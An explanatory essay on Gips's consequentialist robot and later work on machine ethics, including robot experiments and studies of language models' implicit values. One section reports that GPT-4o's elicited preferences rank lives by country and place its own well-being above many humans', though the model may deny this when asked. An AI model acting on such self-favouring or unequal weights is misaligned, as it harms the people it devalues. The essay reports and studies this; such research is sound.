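# James Gips on programming a robot to judge actions by their consequences

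## What would Gips's consequentialist robot consist of?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave morally, and whether a machine can reason about right and wrong at all. One of its early papers, James Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot*, began as a workshop talk in 1991. Gips goes through the main theories of moral philosophy and asks whether a programmer could turn any of them into instructions for a robot. He gives the most detail about a robot that follows consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which actions are judged by the situations they bring about.

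Gips was an American computer scientist who worked mostly on other subjects. In 1970 he and George Stiny invented shape grammars, systems of rules that generate designs by replacing one shape with another. He took his doctorate at Stanford and taught at Boston College from 1976 until his death in June 2018, aged 72. Boston College's obituary is mainly about his work for people with severe disabilities. His EagleEyes system lets a person control a computer with eye movements, which it senses through electrodes, and the later Camera Mouse uses a webcam to track head movements instead.

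Gips gave the talk in May 1991 at a workshop on human and machine cognition in Perdido Key, Florida. An expanded version appeared in *Android Epistemology* (1995), a collection edited by Kenneth Ford, Clark Glymour and Patrick Hayes, whose other contributors included Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. The same editors left the chapter out of their 2006 successor volume, judging by the table of contents that McCarty (2022) posted to a humanities mailing list in *android epistemology*. It was reprinted in 2011 in *Machine Ethics*, a Cambridge University Press anthology. Anderson and Anderson (2011), who edited that anthology, call the article "seminal" in their *Introduction* to its section on approaches to machine ethics.

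Gips starts from the best-known proposal for governing robots, the Three Laws in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Gips sets aside "implementation questions", such as whether a robot can reliably recognise "harm", and objects to the laws on moral grounds: "These are laws for slaves." He wants robots that behave "more like equals, more like ethical people". He doesn't argue the point further, but it shapes the rest of the paper, because a designer who takes an ethical person as the standard has to know what ethical behaviour in a person is. Gips turns to philosophers for an answer.

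Gips finds three types of ethical theory. On a consequentialist theory, the best action now is the one that leads to the best situation later. On a deontological theory, some actions are right or wrong in themselves, whatever their results; Gips's oldest example is the Ten Commandments. Virtue-based theories, which go back to Plato and Aristotle, start from character and put the question "What shall I be?" before "What shall I do?" Consequentialists and deontologists judge a broken promise differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* article explains, a classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people. A deontologist can treat the fact that the agent promised as a direct reason against breaking it.

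### The four parts

Gips writes that, to reason along consequentialist lines, a robot could have ways to describe the situation in the world, generate possible actions, predict the situation that would follow from an action, and evaluate how good a situation is. He gives no example of the four working together, but the household robot that Cloos (2005) proposes in *The Utilibot Project* can serve as one. It would mop floors, make tea and watch over its owner's health. Such a robot might be in a kitchen with a dirty floor just before noon. An elderly man lives in the house, and a neighbour usually drops in at twelve.

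The description has to record that the floor is dirty and tiled, what time it is, where the man is, and that the neighbour is probably on the way. Cloos would have filled it in using sensors around the house, a wearable monitor for the owner's vital signs, and a map of the hazards in each room.

The generator then lists things the robot might do: mop now, mop tonight, or leave the floor alone. Cloos suggests the robot could also ask the owner whether he will be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

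The predictor then works out the result of each action in turn. If the robot mops now, the tiles are still wet at noon and the neighbour slips. If it waits until tonight, the man eats lunch with the floor still dirty and nobody falls. Gips writes as though each action led to one definite situation. Cloos instead uses probabilities, such as the chance of a fall given a wet kitchen floor. His robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

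Last comes the evaluation function, which scores each predicted situation. Suppose that it gives each person a number for how well things turn out for them, and adds the numbers up. With some invented figures:

| Action | Resident | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop now | +3 | −40 | −37 |
| Mop tonight | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Leave the floor dirty | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The robot waits until tonight. If it also considers probabilities, its choice depends on how likely the neighbour is to fall. If the chance is one in ten, mopping now scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the robot still waits. If the chance is one in a hundred, mopping now scores 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, and the robot mops immediately.

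Gips concedes the "extreme difficulty" of writing a program that predicts what an action will do, but he places the "ethical" component of the system in the evaluation function alone. A burglar's robot would also need a description of the house, a list of possible moves and a forecast for each, and having them would make it neither better nor worse morally. In the kitchen example, if the neighbour's column were deleted from the table, the same robot with the same forecasts would mop at once, because only its standard for a good situation would have changed. Consequentialism also supports this placement, since if only results can make an action right, moral judgement can enter only where results are judged. The designer of a deontological robot could put a test earlier, on the list of possible actions, and strike off lies and broken promises before the forecasting began.

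The division is not quite as clean as Gips makes it. An evaluation function can score only what the description contains, so a designer who leaves the neighbour's visits out of the description excludes the neighbour just as much as one who deletes the column. Similarly, if the generator never produces the option of asking the owner, no evaluation function can select it.

### The formula

Gips writes the evaluation function in a general form:

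Σ wᵢpᵢ

The index *i* runs over the people in the situation. For each person, pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or goodness the situation brings them, and wᵢ is the weight given to that measure. The robot multiplies each pᵢ by its wᵢ and adds up the results, as the sign Σ indicates. It does this for the situation that each action on its list would produce, then chooses the action with the largest sum.

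Utilitarianism, the best known of these schemes, is a special case of the formula. Jeremy Bentham proposed in the late eighteenth century that one should do whatever produces the largest surplus of pleasure over pain, with each person counting equally. To build Bentham's robot, the programmer sets every weight to the same positive number, say 1, and lets pᵢ stand for person *i*'s pleasure minus that person's pain. The totals in the table are calculated this way, provided that the figures measure pleasure and pain. Any positive number gives the same ranking of actions, as long as everyone has the same weight. Unequal weights can change the ranking, and deleting the neighbour's column amounted to giving the neighbour a weight of 0.

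The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism down into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Gips's design fixes several of them: only consequences matter; the robot judges each act by that act's own results rather than those of a general rule; it must do the best thing available rather than something good enough; and the value of a situation is the sum of its values for the people in it. The programmer still has to decide whether the good is pleasure or something else, whether everybody counts, and whether they count equally. The design therefore allows even egoism, in which the egoist's own weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Some philosophers would not call egoism consequentialist, because they require that an outcome be equally good from every point of view.

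The formula is also too narrow. Gips presents it as the form of consequentialist evaluation schemes, but some consequentialists reject adding up values. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and a consequentialist who agrees with him may rank complete outcomes directly. Moore also counted beauty and truth among the goods, and it is not obvious which person's pᵢ should include the value of a beautiful landscape. A robot with such an ethics could keep all four of Gips's parts, but its evaluation function would not be a weighted sum over persons.

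### Utilitarianism and utility functions

Because of its name, utilitarianism is easily confused with the utility functions of economics and AI. A utility function is any rule that gives outcomes numerical scores for an agent to act on, and it need not measure anyone's happiness. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome blames economists for the confusion because they use "utility" in two senses. The first is a person's well-being, and utilitarians proper work out how good a situation is by adding up everyone's utility in this sense. The second is the value of a function that represents preferences, so that one thing has greater utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. This second definition doesn't require the preferred thing to be good for the person or for anyone else.

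With scores of the second sort, only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter, so the scores are not amounts of anything. The *utility function* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent choosing between ice creams. The agent would choose exactly as before if one doubled all its scores or added 5 to each, because the step from vanilla to chocolate would still be, say, 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. The entry therefore describes the theory of expected utility as "something entirely different from utilitarianism".

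The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that the utility function inferred from a person's choices under risk belongs in ethics because it shows how much importance that person attaches to various goals. Kenneth Arrow had denied this in 1951. He argued that the function's scale has no special ethical significance, because one could replace the function with its square and describe the same behaviour by a slightly different rule. Broome sides with Arrow on this argument and thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, but he adds that Harsanyi could have drawn a much better argument from his own work.

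A utilitarian robot's utility function is Gips's sum with equal weights, but robots with other utility functions need not be utilitarian. A robot could have the same four parts and score situations by the number of goats in Texas, as in the encyclopedia's example of an absurd theory that looks only at consequences.

In the first version of the Utilibot that Cloos sketches, the robot scores situations by the vital signs of a single user, from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal readings. The second version adds pleasure and pain, and the third adds another person. In Gips's terms, the first version gives one person all the weight, and it measures health where Bentham would have measured pleasure. It would be more accurate to call it a maximising agent with a benevolent objective than to call it, as Cloos does, a robot guided by utilitarianism. A maximising agent always picks the action with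 the highest score or expected score on its objective.

### Gips's verdict

Gips asks which type of ethical theory could support automated ethical reasoning. He sees "a tremendous problem of measurement" in consequentialist theories, because adding up happiness requires scores that can be added, or at least compared, across people. He allows that these theories may be the most "scientific" and the easiest to put into a robot, as they might seem at first glance, but he writes that deontological theories "seem to offer more hope".

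Gips has in mind the ten rules in the philosopher Bernard Gert's book *Morality* (1988). Seven are prohibitions: don't kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom, deprive of pleasure, deceive or cheat. The other three are to keep your promises, obey the law and do your duty. These rules can conflict, for example when a robot's keeping a promise might cause someone pain. Gert allows a rule to be broken when an impartial rational person could publicly advocate allowing the violation, which Gips finds "reasonable but tough to implement". He expects Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on a maxim that one could will to be a universal law, to be similarly hard to implement. In discussing the virtues, he sees a similarity between Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts and connectionism, the approach to AI that trains networks of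 simple units instead of writing out explicit rules.

Gips mildly prefers rules, and the case for that preference is weak. He does not show how a program would work out what an impartial rational person could advocate. And a robot that obeys "Don't cause pain" has to predict pain, just as the consequentialist robot does. It does not have to add up different people's pleasures and pains, though, which is where Gips saw the difficulty.

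Gips calls the paper "speculative" and says he means it "to raise questions rather than answer them". It contains no program of his own. The first actual computer system of this sort he had heard of was one that Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford described at the same workshop. Gips wanted more of them for a reason he took from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that a person does not really understand something until he can teach it to a computer. Gips thought moral philosophy did badly by that test because, although there are "books and books" on particular ethical systems, the systems often turn out not to be detailed enough to program.

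## Whose happiness would the robot count?

A programmer who builds Gips's evaluation function has to choose a weight for each person, and Gips describes five ways to do so. A utilitarian weights everyone equally, which Gips calls universalist. An egoist counts only himself, which "eases the calculations, but doesn't make for a pleasant fellow". An ethical altruist does the reverse, giving himself a weight of 0 and everyone else a positive weight.

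Gips bases the other two schemes on objections to the universalist one. The first objection is that utilitarianism may raise total happiness at the expense of a few unlucky people, so one might give extra weight to those who are worse off. The second is that few people seem to live up to the utilitarian ideal. Gips asks whether you would give up the life of a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country, and suggests that most people perhaps give more weight to those they know better.

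Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions that affect Ann, Ben and Cho. Action A gives Ann +6, Ben +6 and Cho −5. Action B gives Ann +2, Ben +2 and Cho +1. In the egoist and altruist rows below, the agent is Cho. In the last row, the agent is a friend of Ann's who counts Ann's happiness double.

| Scheme | Weights (Ann, Ben, Cho) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
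| Universalist | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 5 | A |
| Egoist | 0, 0, 1 | −5 | 1 | B |
| Altruist | 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 4 | A |
| Extra weight for the worse-off (Cho) | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 6 | B |
| Extra weight for a friend (Ann) | 2, 1, 1 | 13 | 7 | A |

Doubling Cho's weight saves Cho here. But if A gives Ann and Ben +20 each, A wins again, by 30 to 6. If *w* is Cho's weight, the robot chooses A whenever Ann and Ben together gain more than 4 + 6*w* from it. With a larger weight, Ann and Ben must gain more before the robot sacrifices Cho, but no finite weight rules out the sacrifice. A programmer who wanted to forbid it would have to add a rule separate from the sum.

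The extra weight also protects Cho only if Cho is already badly off. If Ann and Ben are poorer, the same scheme doubles their weights, and A wins by 19 to 9.

### Who counts as a person?

Gips also asks "who (or what) is to count as a person". He asks whether women count, or strangers, or people from other countries, of other races or of other religions, and then asks about people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. He does not answer these questions, though he remarks that one can trace the idea of a person through history. Many past societies would have been wrong about the first group, so a programmer who copied the common opinion of the day might well build in a similar mistake.

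*Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, an essay that cites Gips, argues for a continuous scale of moral standing instead of a yes-or-no category such as *person*. A programmer could then choose any weight from 0 to 1, giving a whale a fraction of a human's weight, and would not have to name the day on which a fetus goes from counting for nothing to counting fully. But small weights add up. If a hen has a weight of 0.001, ten thousand hens count for as much as ten people with the same amount at stake, and someone who thinks the right weight is 0.0001 will want a robot that often acts differently.

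In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) call open choices of this kind the "free variables" of consequentialism and discuss many on which people's intuitions conflict. Gips settles some of them in his formula without comment. Classic utilitarianism, for example, considers the total good rather than the average per person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Totals and averages always rank actions the same way when the number of people is fixed, but some actions change that number. If a variant of action B also brought a fourth person, Dee, into existence with a score of +1, the total would rise from 5 to 6 while the average would fall from 1.67 to 1.5. A robot would therefore prefer the variant if it compared totals, but the original if it compared averages.

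People who call themselves utilitarians disagree about such things too, and mostly get along. Shulman and his colleagues therefore compare a machine of human-level ability, built to carry out one ethical theory, with people who profess the same principles. A human utilitarian whose theory recommended something monstrous would probably hesitate, because the theory is only part of how that person makes moral judgments. A machine whose morality was all in its evaluation function would have nothing to make it hesitate. Shulman and his colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology, the study of how people actually make moral judgments. Gips had similarly wondered whether a programmer should follow Mother Teresa around, ask her why she does what she does, and try to put her reasoning into a program.

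### Robots as moral saints

A utilitarian must consider at every moment how to do the most good. In Gips's examples, someone about to eat in a restaurant ought to ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children in Ethiopia, and someone on the way to the movies ought to stay home and send the ticket money to an organisation that inoculates newborns. Critics have complained that nobody could live like this. A person who did would be a moral saint, an agent that does the morally best thing at every moment, even if that means sacrificing its own life and projects. Few humans manage it, Gips writes, "But a robot could." A government or a wealthy philanthropist could build thousands of such robots and send them out to help people. He is not sure that we would like the results, and recalls the saying that the road to hell is paved with good intentions.

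Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, discusses the idea using the 2004 film *I, Robot*. In one scene, a robot can try to rescue either the hero, Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, or a little girl, who has an 11% chance. It rescues Spooner, who never forgives robots for it. Grau points out that a utilitarian robot might have tried to save the girl instead, since she had more life ahead of her and probably more joy. Given the film's odds, saving her would have to do a little over four times as much good as saving Spooner to justify that choice. But Grau thinks Spooner objects to the robot calculating at all.

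The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about human utilitarians. He argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger should be moved by the thought that she is his wife. If he also needs the thought that morality permits saving one's wife, he has "one thought too many". Susan Wolf, in her essay "Moral Saints", argued that morality so dominates a saint's life that there seems to be no personal self left to live it. Grau finds these objections powerful when the agent is human. A robot, however, need not have personal relationships or projects, and its designer can leave out the kind of self that would want them. A robot with no well-being also has no *p* of its own to enter in the sum, so it makes no difference whether its programmer chooses the universalist scheme or an altruist one that treats everyone else equally.

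Grau agrees with Gips that sainthood should be easier for robots, but adds that if designers can build saintly robots without inner conflict, it may be immoral to build one with a human-like self that it must then suppress. For the same reason, he worries about Gips's dismissal of Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves". He sees nothing wrong with making machines to serve us as long as they lack sentience, autonomy and that kind of self, and he thinks we may have a duty not to make them any more like us.

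None of this helps Cho. Grau gives the example of a doctor who kills one healthy but lonely person and uses the organs to save five others, who will have more happiness between them than that one person ever could. He explains what is wrong with this by citing John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarians apply to a whole society a principle of choice that suits one individual. A person may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. When Cho loses 5 so that Ann and Ben can gain, the loss and the benefit go to different people. Utilitarianism, in Rawls's words, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes no difference to the victim whether the agent is a human or a robot, so Grau concludes that we have strong grounds for rejecting robots that would treat humans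 as a utilitarian would.

A utilitarian can answer that people would stop going to a hospital that harvested its patients, so a robot that predicted well would leave the lonely man alone. That is probably true of most real cases, but it makes the man's safety depend on the robot's prediction. Grau notes that the film gives no reason to think its central computer has miscalculated when it takes control of humanity to save it from destroying itself, yet the audience is still meant to want the computer stopped. Gips mentions giving extra weight to the worse-off as a remedy for injustice, but this doesn't meet the objection either, because it only changes how much benefit to others would justify sacrificing someone. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks any amount of benefit could justify it. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save a million may think the weighted sum gives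 the right answer.

Grau does think that sentient machines without individual identities should treat one another on utilitarian principles, and that people should treat them that way too. On this view, these robots would count toward total happiness, but they would lack the rights that protect a human from being sacrificed to increase it.

### Changing one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a robot much like the one Gips describes, with separate modules that generate actions, predict their outcomes and evaluate them. They used two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall. One stood in for a human and the other was its assistant. The arena had a correct button and a wrong button, and only the assistant had the information about which was which. About once a second, the assistant evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right-hand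 button, and pointing to either one. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each robot higher the farther it would be from the wrong button.

One line of code turned the two scores into a verdict. When that line used only the human's score, the assistant left the "human" alone if it was heading for the right button, but waved and pointed if it was heading for the wrong one. When the line used only the assistant's own score, the assistant went to the right button itself, whatever the "human" was doing. When the line multiplied the human's score by −1, the assistant pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was heading for the right one.

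The first two versions are Gips's altruist and egoist. The aggressive version has a negative weight, which his formula allows but none of his five schemes uses. The experiment was small, with three runs plotted for each situation, and the "human" was a machine that went wherever the assistant pointed. The experiment shows how little code separates the three versions when the designer puts all the ethics in one place, as Gips proposed. The prediction module, the hard part to build, works equally well for all three. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot prevent misuse by themselves and that law and regulation will be needed.

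### Unequal values in language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no such line to inspect, because its developers train it on text and never write an evaluation function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer one from models' choices. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. The researchers sampled each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and then fitted a score to every outcome, so that a wider gap between two scores meant that the model chose the higher-scoring outcome more consistently. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the scores predicted 92% of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a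 simulated model that answered at random.

To compare lives, the team varied the number of people, *N*, as well as their country, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Two groups have the same value where their curves give the same score. In an invented example, if *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 1.6 higher for the first, one life in the first is worth about five in the second, because ln(5) is about 1.6. GPT-4o's scores put lives in the United States significantly below lives in China, and those in China below lives in Pakistan, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. The scores also put GPT-4o's own well-being above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American.

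These exchange rates resemble Gips's weights but are not quite the same. In his sum, saving 2,000 people is worth twice as much as saving 1,000 if each person gains equally, but on the fitted curve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds no more than going from one to two. Mazeika and colleagues state that they don't use "utility" as a synonym for utilitarian moral philosophy. They also concede that absolute prohibitions fit badly on such a scale, because expressing them would require infinite values.

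The prompt is also open to criticism because it describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model can prefer one without assuming that the people in the other will die. Forcing a choice also affects the answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two rating scales. The model valued all the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale without one. The hierarchy may still reflect a real leaning, since a forced choice can reveal one that a polite neutral answer hides. But it seems very unlikely that a model would sacrifice ten people for one because of a preference that disappears when it can rate them equally.

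*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) reports that the order in which models rank countries shifts with the context in which they are deployed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) again found unequal scores, with people in Kenya, Ethiopia and DR Congo near the top, and then tested whether models do better work for outcomes they score highly. Blinded judges compared 8,400 pairs of work, each with one piece tied to a high-scoring outcome and one to a low-scoring outcome. More than half the pairs were ties, and the main result was null. Mazeika's team had found that more capable models increasingly give their highest-scoring answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but this still tests only what a model says it would choose. The unequal scores seem to be a real pattern in how models answer forced-choice questions, but there is little evidence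 so far that models use them as weights when they act.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the scores by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The citizens were language models playing people drawn from US census data, so the experiment shows that training can shift the scores but doesn't settle whose preferences they should match.

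### The robot as adviser

Gips suggests that an ethical robot might serve best as an adviser, telling people what action would be best and why. In Cho's case, a human would then decide whether to act on the weighted sum. Grau thinks a utilitarian machine would be unsuitable even as an adviser, at least on acts that affect other people.

The robot might also have trouble getting people to listen to it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. They then saw advice from either a human expert or an AI and rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater good, while the others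 said that killing is just wrong. Participants trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less in cases like the baby's, where the death is the means of saving the others. When the death was only a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room of six patients to a room with one soldier, they trusted utilitarian advisers more, but mainly because more of them agreed with the advice. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants trusted the non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of case.

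The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping strangers, such as whether to give money to an effective charity abroad or towards a guide dog for a child at one's son's school. Only 22% of participants favoured the utilitarian side in these dilemmas, and they again trusted utilitarian advisers less. This time the difference in trust vanished after controlling for agreement. It remained for advice to kill, where it was larger for human advisers than for AI ones, perhaps because people expect an AI to be utilitarian anyway. In the last study, 377 people saw four patterns of advice and guessed who had given each. The largest share, 48.5%, guessed that the AI was the adviser who always recommended the sacrifice. Participants most trusted the adviser who always refused it.

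These are one-off judgments by British volunteers about hypothetical emergencies. An adviser that people distrust may also still be right, but trust matters for Gips's proposal because an adviser can do good only if somebody takes its advice.

Language models only half fit the expectation that an AI will be utilitarian. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested models on the two parts of utilitarianism that Myers and Everett distinguish, harming some people to help more and helping everyone impartially. The models strongly rejected the harm and strongly endorsed the impartial help, a combination that matches neither ordinary people's views nor the standard moral theories. If newer models are similar, someone who asks one about both dilemmas will probably be told that the baby should live and that the money should go abroad. A slight majority of people with a view on the baby would agree,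 but most of Myers and Everett's participants would not agree about the money.

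## Could the robot measure happiness, predict outcomes and finish the calculation?

A utilitarian robot needs numbers to add up and must finish the calculation in time, whether it acts or only gives advice. Gips worries most about how to measure happiness. He concedes in half a sentence that predicting the effects of actions is extremely hard, and his only remark about the amount of calculation is that egoism "eases" it. Later authors make the detailed argument that a consequentialist robot could never finish its calculations.

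### Measuring happiness

Gips asks how anyone could predict well-being "in a way that is additive, or even comparable". To compare two people's well-being, the robot has to know whether Ann is happier than Ben. Adding their well-being together also requires knowing whether Ann's gain is bigger than Ben's loss. For that, the robot has to put both people's well-being on one scale with a common unit, which is known as interpersonal comparison.

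Suppose the robot can do either of two things for Ann and Ben:

| Action | Ann | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

On the original figures, A wins by 8 to 7. If the programmer doubles all of Ben's numbers, B wins by 11 to 10, though Ben himself hasn't changed. As with the ice-cream scores, doubling makes no difference to what he would choose, so the programmer cannot tell from his choices which scale is right. Adding 100 to all his numbers would not change the result, because both totals would rise equally. One can match two thermometers by putting them in the same water, but nobody knows how to put Ann and Ben in the same state of happiness.

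Doubling Ben's scale has the same effect on the sum as raising his weight from 1 to 2, so giving everyone a weight of 1 is not enough to make everyone count equally. If the robot could compare levels of happiness but not gains and losses, it could still favor whoever was worst off, though it would no longer be a utilitarian. On the original figures it would choose B, where the unhappier person has 3 instead of 2.

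People often compare different people's gains and losses, for instance when a parent gives the window seat to the child who cares more about it. That suggests such comparisons mean something, but it doesn't help a programmer much, because the parent can't state the rule behind the choice.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to state one. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences, whether or not this gives them pleasure. Earlier formal versions of the theory start from a list of agents whose utility functions are already known. Oesterheld starts instead from a cellular automaton, a simulated world of cells that each have one of a few states and all change together by a fixed rule. Nothing in such a world is labelled as an agent, so he treats every finite pattern of cells as a possible one. He then asks which utility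 function someone would have been trying to maximise by choosing that pattern, and answers with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here *s* is the pattern and *u* is a utility function that scores whole histories of the world. P(s | u) is high if the pattern is good at bringing about what *u* scores highly, and P(u) is higher for simpler functions. A pattern's welfare is the average score that all possible utility functions give the world's history, weighted by these probabilities. The value of the history is the sum of the welfare of every pattern that ever exists. Inert patterns should drop out of the calculation, because their most likely utility functions score every history the same.

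This answers part of Gips's question, since it derives each *p* from physical facts and doesn't need a list of who counts. But it leaves the choice of unit open. Oesterheld notes that *u* and 2*u* express the same preferences although 2*u* counts for more in the sum, and he sets the problem aside. He mentions that every utility function could be confined to the range from 0 to 1. If each function is scaled over only the two situations on offer, Ann's better outcome becomes 1 and her worse outcome 0, and the same goes for Ben. Each action then totals 1, so the actions tie, because the rescaling has made Ann's gain of 3 and Ben's gain of 2 the same size. If each function is scaled over everything that could ever happen, the other preferences of someone who cares enormously about one remote possibility will count for less.

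The formula is also incomputable. No program could work it out in full, even for a simulated grid, so it doesn't give a robot any measurements. Still, *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, which Oesterheld originally wrote as part of the same paper, may be right to argue that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise.

Cloos takes a more practical route by having the Utilibot score vital signs. Healthy readings are much the same in everyone, so a scale based on them is less arbitrary than one based on reported pleasure. He gives a temperature of 108°F or more, which he treats as fatal, a score of −1000, and suggests −800 for a fever of 104°F. But if a neutral outcome scores 0, a robot that maximises expected utility will treat that fever as equivalent to an 80% chance of death. Hardly anyone would agree, and more accurate temperature readings wouldn't fix the problem.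 The robot doesn't need to compare utilities between people until the version with a second person. Cloos suggests game theory for that version, but game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, normally takes each person's utilities as given.

### Predicting what an action will do

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote an advisory program, Jeremy, that does Bentham's arithmetic and leaves the forecasting to its user. For each possible action, the user enters the number of people affected and, for each person, the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from −2 to 2, its duration and its probability. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total.

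Suppose the user could visit a friend, with a 0.8 probability of giving the friend a pleasure of 2 for one day, or send a book, with a 0.5 probability of giving a pleasure of 1 for three days. The visit scores 1.6 and the book 1.5, so Jeremy recommends the visit. If the user raises the probability estimate for the book from 0.5 to 0.6, the book scores 1.8 and Jeremy recommends it instead. The program also assumes an answer to the measurement problem, treating a mild pleasure lasting two days as equal to a strong one lasting one day, and one person's 2 as equal to another's.

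The Andersons argue that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same information, because people tend to estimate instead of doing the sum, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of their options. Della Foresta, in an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, goes further and argues that a machine would compute utility more reliably and impartially than people ever could. A machine would surely be better at the arithmetic, but the hard part of choosing between the visit and the book is guessing the values to add, and if those guesses are bad, the total will be too. The unequal scores that language models gave to lives in different countries also suggest that machines aren't automatically impartial.

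Cloos proposes that the Utilibot make its own forecasts using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. One network would cover the user's health, including the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure. Another would cover the house, including the probability of poisoning given carbon monoxide in the air. The robot would combine both networks with the actions open to it, and a planner would choose a sequence of actions, since what the robot does now affects what it can do later. The probabilities would come from medical experts and published statistics, and the robot would adjust them as it gathered data about its user.

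Cloos's example of a stroke shows that a robot could do harm even with good sensors. The robot would call the emergency services, give oxygen and offer the user an aspirin, all of which he describes as non-threatening. Aspirin can help if a clot caused the stroke, but it can make things worse if bleeding caused it, and doctors usually need a brain scan to tell which it was.

The Utilibot was only a proposal. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that really did predict what its actions would lead to. They gave it a "consequence engine", a simulator that tries out each possible action before the robot acts. In their illustration, a robot and a human are both near a hole in the ground. The human is walking towards it, and the engine scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

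| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot looks after itself. Otherwise it does whatever is least dangerous for the human, so here it goes ahead to the right and bumps into her before she falls. Winfield's robot judges actions by their consequences, but it isn't utilitarian. A robot that minimised total danger would also bump into her here, since 8 is less than 10. But if the collision scored 7 for the robot instead of 4, the total would be 11, and the robot that minimised total danger would let her fall, while Winfield's would still save her.

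Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 cm square in their experiments. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human and could not sense the hole. Every half second, A simulated about 30 possible destinations, looking ten seconds ahead. On its own, A avoided the hole every time. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its route and got in the way, and H's collision avoidance turned H away from the hole.

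In the last trial, a second stand-in, H2, headed for the hole from the same distance at the same time. Winfield gives the results of the 33 runs in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it always had time to save one. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, then noticing the other and changing course, because it restarted its evaluation every half second with no memory of what it had been doing. The team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should write it.

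A's forecasts were good partly because the team had removed most of the difficulty. A had the hole's location, a camera system supplied everyone's positions, and the simulation assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield disagrees with Gips, arguing that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation and that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. His working robot supports this for holes and collisions, but nobody has a comparable simulator for predicting how lonely an old man will feel if his neighbour stops visiting.

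### Finishing the calculation

Robot A's dithering also gives an idea of how long the calculation could take. A compared only single destinations, not plans such as "head off H, then go after H2". With 30 destinations there are 900 possible plans of one or two steps, counting different orders separately. At 30 simulations every half second, A would have needed 15 seconds to try them all. In one failed run, A detected the danger to both robots 5.7 seconds after the start, and by 10.5 seconds after the start it was too late to save either.

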